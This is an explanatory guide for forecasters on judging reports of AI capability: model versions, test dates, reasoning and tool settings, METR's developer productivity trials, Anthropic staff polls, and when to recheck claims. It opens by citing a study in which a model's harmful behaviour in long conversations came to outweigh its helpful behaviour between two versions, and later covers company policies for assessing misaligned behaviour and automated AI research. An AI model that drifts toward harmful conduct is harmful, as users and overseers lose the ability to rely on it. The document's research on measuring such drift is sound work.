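A model's behavior can still change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Small differences between dates may be noise, though, because Chen and colleagues found that a single version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when they asked again.

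It helps to look for a dated identifier, such as gpt-4-0613 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. If the source gives only a name that the company can point at newer versions, the test date is worth recording next to it. Researchers who reach models through an intermediary may not know the version. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and did not log which version answered. It does give early April 2026 as the collection date, which narrows down the possible versions.

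### The date

If the source doesn't give a test date, the tests can still be dated to a range. They can't have ended before the release of the newest model tested, and they probably ended before the paper was submitted. Many journals print the submission date as "received." For a preprint, the date of the first version is the one to use, since a revised version may include new experiments.

Both bounds can be wrong. Reviewers often ask for additional experiments, so some results in a journal article may be later than its submission date. Some testers also get models before the public does. For instance, Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early model, Mythos Preview, for the tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). If a much better model came out between the two bounds, it is worth keeping both dates and checking whether your conclusion depends on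 which is right.

An interview date is only the latest date when a participant could have used the tools they describe. The participants who told Field and colleagues in August or September 2025 that AI could handle tasks of one to two hours may have been describing tools they had last tried that spring. A product name or a mention of a recent project can help narrow the date. Without such a clue, the earliest date is unknown, and the statement is weaker evidence about the best models of that autumn.

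### Access, settings and scaffold

If a company's best internal model fails at something, the weaker models it sells at the time will probably fail too, but a public model's failure is much weaker evidence about internal models. So a limit that an OpenAI or Anthropic employee reports from everyday work usually covers more models than one reported by an outsider. When the source doesn't specify whether the speaker used a free, paid or internal model, the speaker's employer is the best clue. A university researcher probably used a public model, possibly the free one.

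Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often turn this up, down or off. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* is a good example of how to report this setting. All the models in its main tests used the same scaffold and ran at high reasoning effort, with up to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per call.

If a paper doesn't state the reasoning setting, other details may reveal it. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* limited answers to 64 tokens, which is far too short for extended reasoning, so its results show how the models perform with little or no extended reasoning. Tests run before OpenAI introduced its o1 models in late 2024 almost certainly had no such setting.

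When a report doesn't mention tools, it is harder to tell whether the model had any. A printed prompt that contains only a question suggests that it had none, but a chat product may search the web without the user asking. Unless there is evidence, it is better to record both the tools and the scaffold as "not stated". The limit is then weaker evidence than if the testers had used high effort and good tools, which might have been enough to overcome it.

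### Attempts and the human comparison

A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts will fail a single try four times out of five, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). One failed try is therefore consistent with a model that could often do the task if someone ran it several times and checked the results. Even ten failures in a row don't rule out a success rate of about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten tries about 5% of the time.

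*The Capability Frontier* (2026) argues that benchmarks understate what models can do because they usually report one model on one run. The researchers calculated how well people could do on 16 benchmarks by picking the best answer across 21 models and repeated attempts. The calculation assumes that someone always recognizes the best answer, which is realistic for code that can be tested but not for a research plan, so repeated attempts matter less for research plans. If a source does not give the number of attempts, it is reasonable to assume one for a personal anecdote. In a paper, error bars or the word "runs" may show whether there were more.

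The last thing to check is whether the source compared the model with experts, beginners or nobody, and, if it used people, how much time they had and whether they could use the internet. People may also be unreliable at a task that models do unreliably. Without a human comparison, a source can show that a model failed, but not that the people whose work you expect AI to take over would do better.

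### How much published papers leave out

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often papers report these facts. They searched OpenAlex, a catalog of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models, and found 112,303. They then used DeepSeek's V4 Flash model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task, in a field such as medicine, law or coding, and reported a numerical result.

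The median gap was 10.45 ECI points across the 12,668 papers for which the best model tested could be compared with the public frontier, and it was growing by 4.07 points a year. The frontier was rising by about 12.5 points a year, so the best models researchers tested were improving only about two-thirds as fast.

Most papers left out the information you would need to date or interpret the result. Among those whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could get:

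- 18.4% gave a test date. The figure was 28% in medicine but only 5% in coding, the field closest to AI research.
- 21.2% of those that tested models with a reasoning setting said whether it was on. Only 2.2% of abstracts did.
- 5.6% of those that tested models able to use tools said whether the models had any.
- 1.2% reported every setting that applied.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts contained conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and this was becoming more common. People who read only abstracts will therefore often see a general claim without being able to tell which system it came from.

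The size of the gap is much less certain than these omissions. When a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83, close to the 3.52 points for the 746 papers with a stated date. That would fit a typical delay of about a year, but those papers may differ in other ways. For example, medical papers give dates more often.

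Papers that say only "ChatGPT" cause similar trouble. Gringras and Salahshoor normally treated it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, the earliest version with an ECI score. In 189 papers where the full text named the actual model, this made the gap too large in 119 cases and never too small. Assuming instead that researchers always used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time lowers the median gap to 2.21 points. That is surely too generous, since many people had the free version, but it shows how much the result depends on which model is assumed.

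Some other results also need care. Two people checked a sample of the model's work, and they agreed on which model was the main one in a paper less often than planned. Their plan required them to stop and fix this, but they did not. They later replaced that judgment with a mechanical rule of using the best model listed. Relying on only one checker would have changed the 52.5% figure to 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the checker. Some gap was also almost inevitable, because nobody can test a public model better than the best one.

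Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference in model age between papers with negative findings and papers with positive ones. Those with negative findings were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, but the confidence interval includes zero. A negative conclusion alone is therefore no reason to suspect an old model, and an old model doesn't make the conclusion false. Their audit is strong evidence that you will have to look for dates and settings, but weak evidence about how far behind any one paper is. Their free tool, FrontierLag, estimates how far a single paper is behind the frontier from its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign.

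In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) used a simpler measure of delay, the time between the release of a study's newest model and the study's publication. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research, and could calculate the delay for about half. On average, it rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. This measure doesn't require a test date, but it combines the model's age at testing with the time spent on writing and peer review. Both studies found that the delay is growing, but their figures can't be used to confirm each other.

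Randomized trials, usually the most trusted kind of medical evidence, were among the most out of date. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints, and only half the trials specified the model's version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the delay more to researchers' choice of models than to the slowness of trials. Among studies of model families that companies were still updating, trials were no further behind than other studies.

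But their method nearly guarantees that result. They date each study by the newest version of the model family available at publication, whichever version the researchers tested. A two-year trial and a two-week experiment that both name GPT-4 and appear in the same quarter therefore get the same delay. A trial that began with a current model can also end up in the "discontinued" group if the company stops updating that family during the trial. Slow research may still explain much of the delay, so the dates of long, careful studies deserve a particularly close look.

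### A checklist for authors

To make the model, date and settings easier to find, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. They want journals to reject papers that lack a few essential items, but their paper and the separate specification for journals give different lists of these items.

| | What authors should report | Essential in the paper | Essential in the specification |
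|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact model identifier | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Provider and access method | | |
| 3 | Dates of access or testing | | Yes |
| 4 | The model's tier within its family, and why they chose it | | |
| 5 | Whether the claim is about the frontier, models in everyday use or one tier | Yes | |
| 6 | What they compared the model with, including versions | | |
| 7 | Whether reasoning was on, if the model has it | Yes | |
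| 8 | Reasoning effort or budget | | |
| 9 | Tools and retrieval of outside information | | |
| 10 | Scaffold and structure of the interaction | | |
| 11 | Prompting strategy | | |
| 12 | Sampling settings and number of runs | | |
| 13 | Whether the conclusion matches the evidence, with suitable caveats | | |

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge the difference but have not resolved it. For forecasting, leaving out the date would be a mistake, because you would be unsure which models to compare the result with. You can sometimes work out a missing reasoning setting from other details, and you can judge for yourself whether a claim is too broad.

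Others also treat the access date as basic. Bin Tareaf and colleagues want trials to report at least the model version, the access date and the settings that control how the model generates text. The *GUIDE-LLM checklist* for behavioral science includes the access date among its minimum requirements. Gringras and Salahshoor say their three essential items would take about two sentences to report, so requiring the date as well would add very little writing.

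### An example: medical advice from chatbots

On February 9, 2026, researchers at Oxford published a study of how well chatbots help the public with medical decisions. The press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), refers to "AI chatbots" in general. *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose pointed out that participants had used only three models, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. By then, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

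The paper itself, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, contains almost everything on the list:

| Fact | What the paper shows |
|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+ |
| As-of date | August 21 to October 14, 2024 |
| Access | Through the companies' programming interfaces |
| Reasoning | None; the authors mention reasoning as something newer models might add |
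| Tools | Web search for Command R+ |
| Scaffold | A chat window on the researchers' own platform |
| Attempts | 600 answers from each model alone, and 600 from each group of participants |
| Human comparison | A control group who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches |

If the paper had not given its test dates, a reader could still have worked out a range. GPT-4o came out on May 13, 2024, and the journal received the paper on May 4, 2025, so the tests must have happened between those dates, apart from any the team added during review. That range is wide but correct. The rule of subtracting 180 days from the publication date would have put the tests in August 2025, ten months after they ended and just after the release of GPT-5.

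Roose was right that the models were old, because the last session took place almost 16 months before publication. Whether their age undermines the study depends on the finding.

The researchers gave each model ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but chose the right level of care, from staying home to calling an ambulance, 56.3% of the time. The second result is a limit of the models, and the one most likely to be out of date. Anyone can check it by giving a newer model the same scenarios, which the team has published.

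The other main finding is that participants using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. They chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. A better score from a newer model tested without users would not overturn this, because the 2024 models could already identify the relevant conditions on their own and that didn't help participants much.

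Still, the models caused some of the trouble people had using them. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. A doctor would have asked for it, and a better model might too. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but only 34% of the conditions they suggested were right, so participants had to pick out the right ones. A newer model could make that easier by suggesting fewer wrong conditions.

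Bean and colleagues say that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether this would help real users. To find out, someone would have to repeat the study with people. The team also tried having a language model play the patient, but these simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results barely predicted how the real ones would do.

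The same distinction applies to reports about AI research. If an engineer says that agents can't debug the company's training code, the cause may be the model, or the agents may not have had access to the logs.

Bean and colleagues summarize their study on their group's website by saying that "chatbots still make terrible doctors." A forecaster would need a more specific summary: in autumn 2024, UK adults who discussed written medical scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ chose the right level of care about as often as people using their usual sources, but were less likely to name a relevant condition.

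## Judging whether a report was accurate when it was made

Once you know the model, date and settings behind a report, you can check whether it was true of that model on that date. This check comes before any test of a newer model, because a success in 2026 doesn't show whether a 2025 report was accurate when it was made, and an error in the older report can distort estimates of progress. For example, if an engineer said in 2025 that agents could handle two-hour tasks when the real limit was 30 minutes, and a careful test a year later finds a limit of four hours, a forecaster who trusts the engineer will see one doubling in 12 months. The limit actually doubled three times, or once every four months.

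If a 2025 model was reported to be unable to do a task that it could have done with better prompts, and a newer model then succeeds, a forecaster who relies on the report will credit the past year with progress that came earlier.

A reader can judge a report by checking whether the speaker measured the result or estimated it, how many tasks it covered, what it was compared with, and what stake the speaker had in the answer. The number of tasks matters as well as the number of attempts. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, so someone who tested it on just one of them had about a one-in-three chance of picking a task it never completed. If they tested it on five, the chance that it never completed any of them was about 1 in 243. These odds assume a random choice, but people tend to retell the failures and successes that struck them.

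The comparison matters most in claims about speed. "Twice as fast" compares how long the work took with how long it would have taken otherwise, and people can be badly wrong about how long it would have taken.

### METR's trial of early 2025

The best evidence of this comes from a randomized trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do real work on open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

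Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. If so, they could use any tool they liked, and mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise they could use no generative AI. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

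They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The table shows what everyone expected and what happened, including the time with AI for a task that would take 100 minutes without it.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | A 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 62 minutes |
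| Developers' forecast before the work | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the work | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But the 20% time saving the developers thought they had made is far outside that range, so the trial is stronger evidence that they misjudged their speed than that AI slowed them down. They believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

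Participants were much better at forecasting how long a task would take than at judging how AI affected their speed. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. So "this took me three hours" is better evidence than "this would have taken me six hours without AI."

The 19% also depends on an adjustment. Tasks with AI allowed had a 34% longer average time before the adjustment, but judging by the developers' forecasts, those tasks were slightly harder to begin with, and the published figure corrects for that. The 19% measures the effect of allowing AI, rather than of using it, because developers used no AI in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings the team checked.

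In a later version of the paper, Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single cause, because 246 tasks are too few to test so many possible causes.

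A fair summary of the study is that in early 2025, experienced developers took longer on large projects they knew well when they could use the best AI tools of the time. The researchers do not conclude that AI slowed programmers in general. Their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or on unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to speed up even developers like these.

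### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published the results and advised against relying on them. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

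The bigger problem was that the trial was missing some developers and tasks. More developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost those who expected the most from it. Among those who stayed, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The data therefore left out tasks that would each have counted as a 90% time saving.

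METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people, though METR thinks they stayed away mainly because they expected more from AI. Some developers did not finish the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

METR concluded that developers were probably getting more out of AI in early 2026 than a year earlier and that its estimates were probably a lower bound, but it called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, put the speed-up at about 20% after adjusting for the mix of tasks and developers. Its author chose values that lean toward a high answer, to see how much of the speed-up selection might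 be hiding, and did not offer the 20% as a best guess.

People have misreported this trial in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged," although it moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. The confusion may come from METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%," where the minus sign means less time. Only METR's own page gives both the direction of the result and the reasons to doubt it.

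### Staff polls at Anthropic

As developers become less willing to work without AI, trials like these get harder to run, and forecasters must rely more on people's estimates of their own productivity. A recent example is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On average, staff estimated that the best internal model multiplied their productivity by about 12, double the estimate they gave a few months earlier when they were using Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

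Earlier answers were lower still. The median in an Anthropic survey in March 2026 was 4 times, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026). LessWrong user wunan quotes a post about an older Anthropic survey, in which heavy users gave a median of 2 times and a mean above 3. The gap between the two shows how a few very high answers can raise an average, and the 12 is an average.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the answers behind the figure of 12 very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The two news reports also describe different quantities. The Indian Express reported that staff were 12 times as productive on average, while Infobae reported that they worked up to 12 times faster.

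A METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April, had shown how much that wording matters. It asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become with it (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would not have bothered with otherwise. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly benefit.

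METR then looked closely at the seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. Two of them had done the work in public, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. It had doubts about two others because their descriptions did not fit what agents seemed able to do, and it lacked the information to judge another two. The last person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this showed more speed or output rather than more value. Seven people are too few to correct Anthropic's figure of 12, but these cases are a good reason not to take it literally.

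A poll can still be useful because it is cheap, can reach people inside a company who would never join a trial, and can show whether answers are rising or falling if the same people are asked the same question again. The rise from about 6 to 12 probably reflects a better model, but it doesn't show that the benefit doubled, because different people may have answered, or the same people may have moved to tasks that suit AI. Small samples also add noise. By METR's count, Anthropic's surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Mythos had 130.

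METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who might be less biased than the people doing the work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define precisely what it is measuring and, preferably, to have a third party run the surveys.

### From more code to faster research

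Counting output avoids relying on people's guesses about their own work, but you still have to judge what the output is worth. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa worked out what that increase could mean for research.

His simplest model treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and the rest has not sped up, producing eight times the code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. He also tried versions in which code can replace other work more or less easily, and the result barely changed.

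Each line of code may also be worth less. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as many and a wide range. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is equivalent to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of the increase in researcher output falls to around 2 times. People also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. His central estimate is 2.5 times, and he says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

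Research also needs compute. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the speed of AI development is the researchers' speed-up to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make development only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of development would take researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

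The same rule can be used to check the poll. If staff really were 12 times as productive, development should be about 3.9 times as fast, but METR put the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Under the rule, a speed-up of 1.9 times corresponds to staff being about 3.2 times as productive, roughly a quarter of what they reported. Because the rule is rough and AI did not cause all of the speed-up, this calculation can test whether the poll result is plausible but can't measure how productive staff were.

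Faster writing also creates more work for whoever has to check it. *Vibe Coding* reports data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, whose individual gains persisted into May 2026 while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. Because *Vibe Coding* made a mistake about METR, its Faros figures are worth checking at the source. But *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bottleneck. It found that output per person rose as employees adopted AI tools, and that human attention then became the limit. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

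### Bias in both directions

Hype and self-selection may inflate what company researchers say, as some interviewees in the study by Field and colleagues suspected. But a company may also have reason to report a low number. Investors may like to hear that AI has made the staff 12 times as productive, but a safety report looks better if AI is not yet speeding up research very much. METR said that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

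An earlier report had a smaller fault of the same kind. In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a staff survey. METR found that the summary had counted one missing response as negative, which is more than 5% of the answers in a survey of fewer than 20 people. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of other evidence. Neither case proves that anyone deliberately distorted the numbers, but both are reasons to ask why a document was written before trusting its figures.

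Professional skepticism can instead lead people to underestimate AI's help. METR's employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group in its survey. METR leans toward the explanation that they know how badly people overestimate AI's help and correct for it. It also considers that they may correct too much or do different work. A university researcher whose colleagues mock bold claims about AI could overcorrect in the same way.

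People may also underrate a tool that they have not learned to use. Only 44% of the developers in the 2025 trial had used Cursor before, but they slowed down by about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These groups were small, so unfamiliarity may still have contributed to the slowdown. For a personal report, it helps to know how many hours the speaker had spent with the tool.

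A speaker may also be remembering an older model, as some of the 2025 interviewees may have been. Scholars can make a similar mistake when they compare studies. METR points out that, apart from its own trials, most of the relevant experiments used AI from 2024 or earlier, while most surveys came later, when agents were much better. Surveys usually show larger gains than experiments, and some of that difference may come from better models rather than wishful thinking.

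### A grading scheme

For a forecast it helps to record how the speaker knows what they claim. Four grades are enough.

| Grade | What the speaker did | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Set the tasks and the comparison in advance, then timed or scored the results | Experienced developers took 19% longer with AI allowed (Becker and colleagues) | Whether people or tasks dropped out, and how far the setting resembles the one you care about |
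| Counted | Added up what happened in ordinary work, without a control group | Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day (Kwa) | Whether the thing counted has kept its value |
| Estimated | Put a number on something nobody observed | Anthropic staff are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI (The Indian Express) | The exact question, who answered it and what they compared |
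| Impression | Gave a general view with no number or defined task | "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish (KSL) | Which model and which work the speaker had in mind |

The grade describes the evidence, so a claim with a low grade can still be true, as McCandlish's impression almost certainly is. A measurement can also be downgraded. METR designed its second trial as a measurement, but so many people and tasks dropped out that its results deserve no more trust than a careful estimate.

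Each claim is best graded separately, because one source often contains several kinds of claim. The 2025 trial produced both a measured slowdown of 19% and an estimated time saving of 20%, from the same people doing the same tasks. If a reported limit is only an impression, you can measure it by running the task several times on the original model, as long as the company hasn't retired it.

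## Deciding when a report needs checking again

Repeating every test after each model release would take too much time. Rechecking a report makes sense when enough time has passed, when a new model or scaffold comes out, or when a related measurement rises sharply.

### Elapsed time

Time is the easiest trigger for a recheck, because it requires only the report's as-of date and an estimate of how fast models improve. A year is too long to wait. The International AI Safety Report first came out in January 2025, and its leaders published an update before the year ended. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) reports that the best systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, had risen by then from 5% to about 25%.

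If a report gives a limit as a task length, you can estimate what the limit is now. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, a limit of *H* hours becomes *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. The table applies this to a two-hour limit from September 2025, which was 15 months old by December 2026.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Doublings in 15 months | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
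| 6 months | Roughly the average pace from 2019 through 2025 | 2.5 | 11 hours |
| 4 months | Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026 | 3.75 | 27 hours |
| 3.6 months | Faisal's figure from METR's November update | 4.2 | 36 hours |

The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had estimated the doubling time at 5.5 months until that spring, and that his colleague Eli Lifland lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to 4.5. Small changes in this number matter more as a report gets older. The extrapolations that use doubling times of four and six months differ by only 19% after three months, but by a factor of 2.4 after 15.

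METR's latest measurement, about 40 hours, is higher than all three extrapolations, while the figure for OpenAI's everyday work is still around two hours. So the 27-hour extrapolation was a third too low for METR's tasks and more than ten times too high for OpenAI's.

The formula fails as a prediction partly because it assumes a constant doubling time. Lifland and colleagues say people strongly disagree about how much the trend should speed up as companies put more computing power and better methods into their models. The formula also describes an average over many tasks, while a reported limit usually concerns one kind of task, which may improve faster or slower than the average.

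A practitioner who says that agents "can't do this reliably" probably has a success rate well above 50% in mind. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but METR (2026) warns that these are not fully independent measurements. METR fits one simple curve to all of a model's results, so getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

The formula works better for choosing a retest date. If *L* is the length of task that would change your forecast, the wait is *t* = *d* × log₂(*L*/*H*), as for any milestone. For example, your forecast might change if agents could do a full day's work of eight hours. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, or eight months at the four-month rate and 12 months at the six-month rate. The September 2025 report was therefore due for a retest between May and September 2026, whatever the retest would have found.

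Many reports name a model but give no task length. For these you can use ECI points. The median gap in the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor was 10.45 points, and the public frontier was rising by about 12.5 points a year. The gap equals 10.45 / 12.5 = 0.84 years, or about ten months of progress.

If progress has doubled to 25 points a year, the frontier covers the same distance in five months. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which gives a little over five months. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times gives about three and a half to seven months. This is only a rough guide to public models, because METR used Anthropic's own version of the index and included unreleased models.

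A new paper can fall as far behind in five months as an older one did in ten, so the shorter time doesn't make it any less out of date. The gap starts on the day of the test and keeps growing. A paper that was 10.45 points behind in September 2025 would be about 26 points behind by December 2026 at the old rate, since the frontier would have moved another 15.6 points.

### A new model or scaffold

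Rechecking only on fixed dates can miss a sudden improvement. Opus 4.6 was released within weeks of Cotra's January forecast, and a recheck scheduled for the summer would have left that forecast wrong for months.

Rechecking a report after every model release is difficult because there are so many releases. A sensible rule is to recheck when a new model scores clearly higher on a general measure, such as ECI, than the model in the original report. A smaller or cheaper version of the same model usually doesn't justify a retest unless price was the reported obstacle.

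Scaffolds deserve the same attention, although they get less publicity. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small losses from poor elicitation compound. If a tester gets 95% of what is possible on each of nine settings, such as tools, prompts and reasoning effort, the combined result is 63% of the model's best performance. At 90% on each, it is 39%. They acknowledge that treating the settings as independent is a simplification, since good tools can partly make up for a poor prompt. Still, because small losses can compound, an update to Claude Code or Codex can be reason enough to retest an old failure on the same model.

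Neither filter works for internal models, because outsiders don't know when a company has a new one. Anthropic finished training three between July and October, and anyone waiting for a public release would have had no reason to recheck a claim about what AI could do inside the company. For internal models, the signal to recheck has to be something the company or its reviewers publish.

### A jump on a related measurement

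Anthropic has published one such measurement, a prototype index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. It uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

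A change like that is a reason to recheck pre-summer claims that Claude needs close direction, but it doesn't show which of them have become false. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so part of the rise could come from changes in what staff write down. The company also found no area of its research in which Claude was fully autonomous, so the jump is no reason to doubt reports that Claude still needs human supervision.

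This trigger is useful because somebody else does the measuring, and because it can reveal progress that a forecaster's favorite benchmark misses. In April the AI Futures Project noted that Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and thought the growing usefulness of coding agents might be an even bigger change than the time-horizon results. Revenue depends on marketing and price as well as capability, but growth that fast would have justified retesting claims that programmers can't rely on agents.

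False alarms are common because a jump in scores may come from new tasks or a new scoring method. The absence of a jump is even less informative, because once the best models solve nearly everything in a test, their scores stop moving even if the models keep improving. Kinniment and colleagues at METR warned in the title of their November update that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure." If a benchmark has saturated, it is safer to go back to judging by elapsed time.

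### Rules that companies and regulators have written down

AI companies have the same problem when they decide that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. They need to know how long that judgment will hold, and several have written rules for when to check it again.

The most detailed is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Its schedule has changed several times:

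| Version | When Anthropic reassesses its models |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | At three-month intervals |
| 2.0, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after the main training run |
| 3.0, February 2026 | In a Risk Report every three to six months |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At the same interval, with each report covering models as of a date up to 30 days before publication |

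Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a company triples both, effective compute rises ninefold.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six after finishing one round three days late. It concluded that the shorter interval led to rushed elicitation (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This is a good argument against rechecking as often as possible, because a hurried test can produce a new report of failure that is less accurate than the old one.

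Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but some events require an extra analysis between reports. One is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. Another is when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models do, either from automated research or from misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish. The policy therefore requires new analysis both after a set time and in response to certain new models, including some that outsiders can't see.

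OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version instead ties testing to events: a new frontier model, a significantly more capable agent, or a change, such as a new feature, that means the earlier assessment no longer applies. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. In the February 2025 version, the company sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level, meant to warn that a model may reach that level before the next round of tests.

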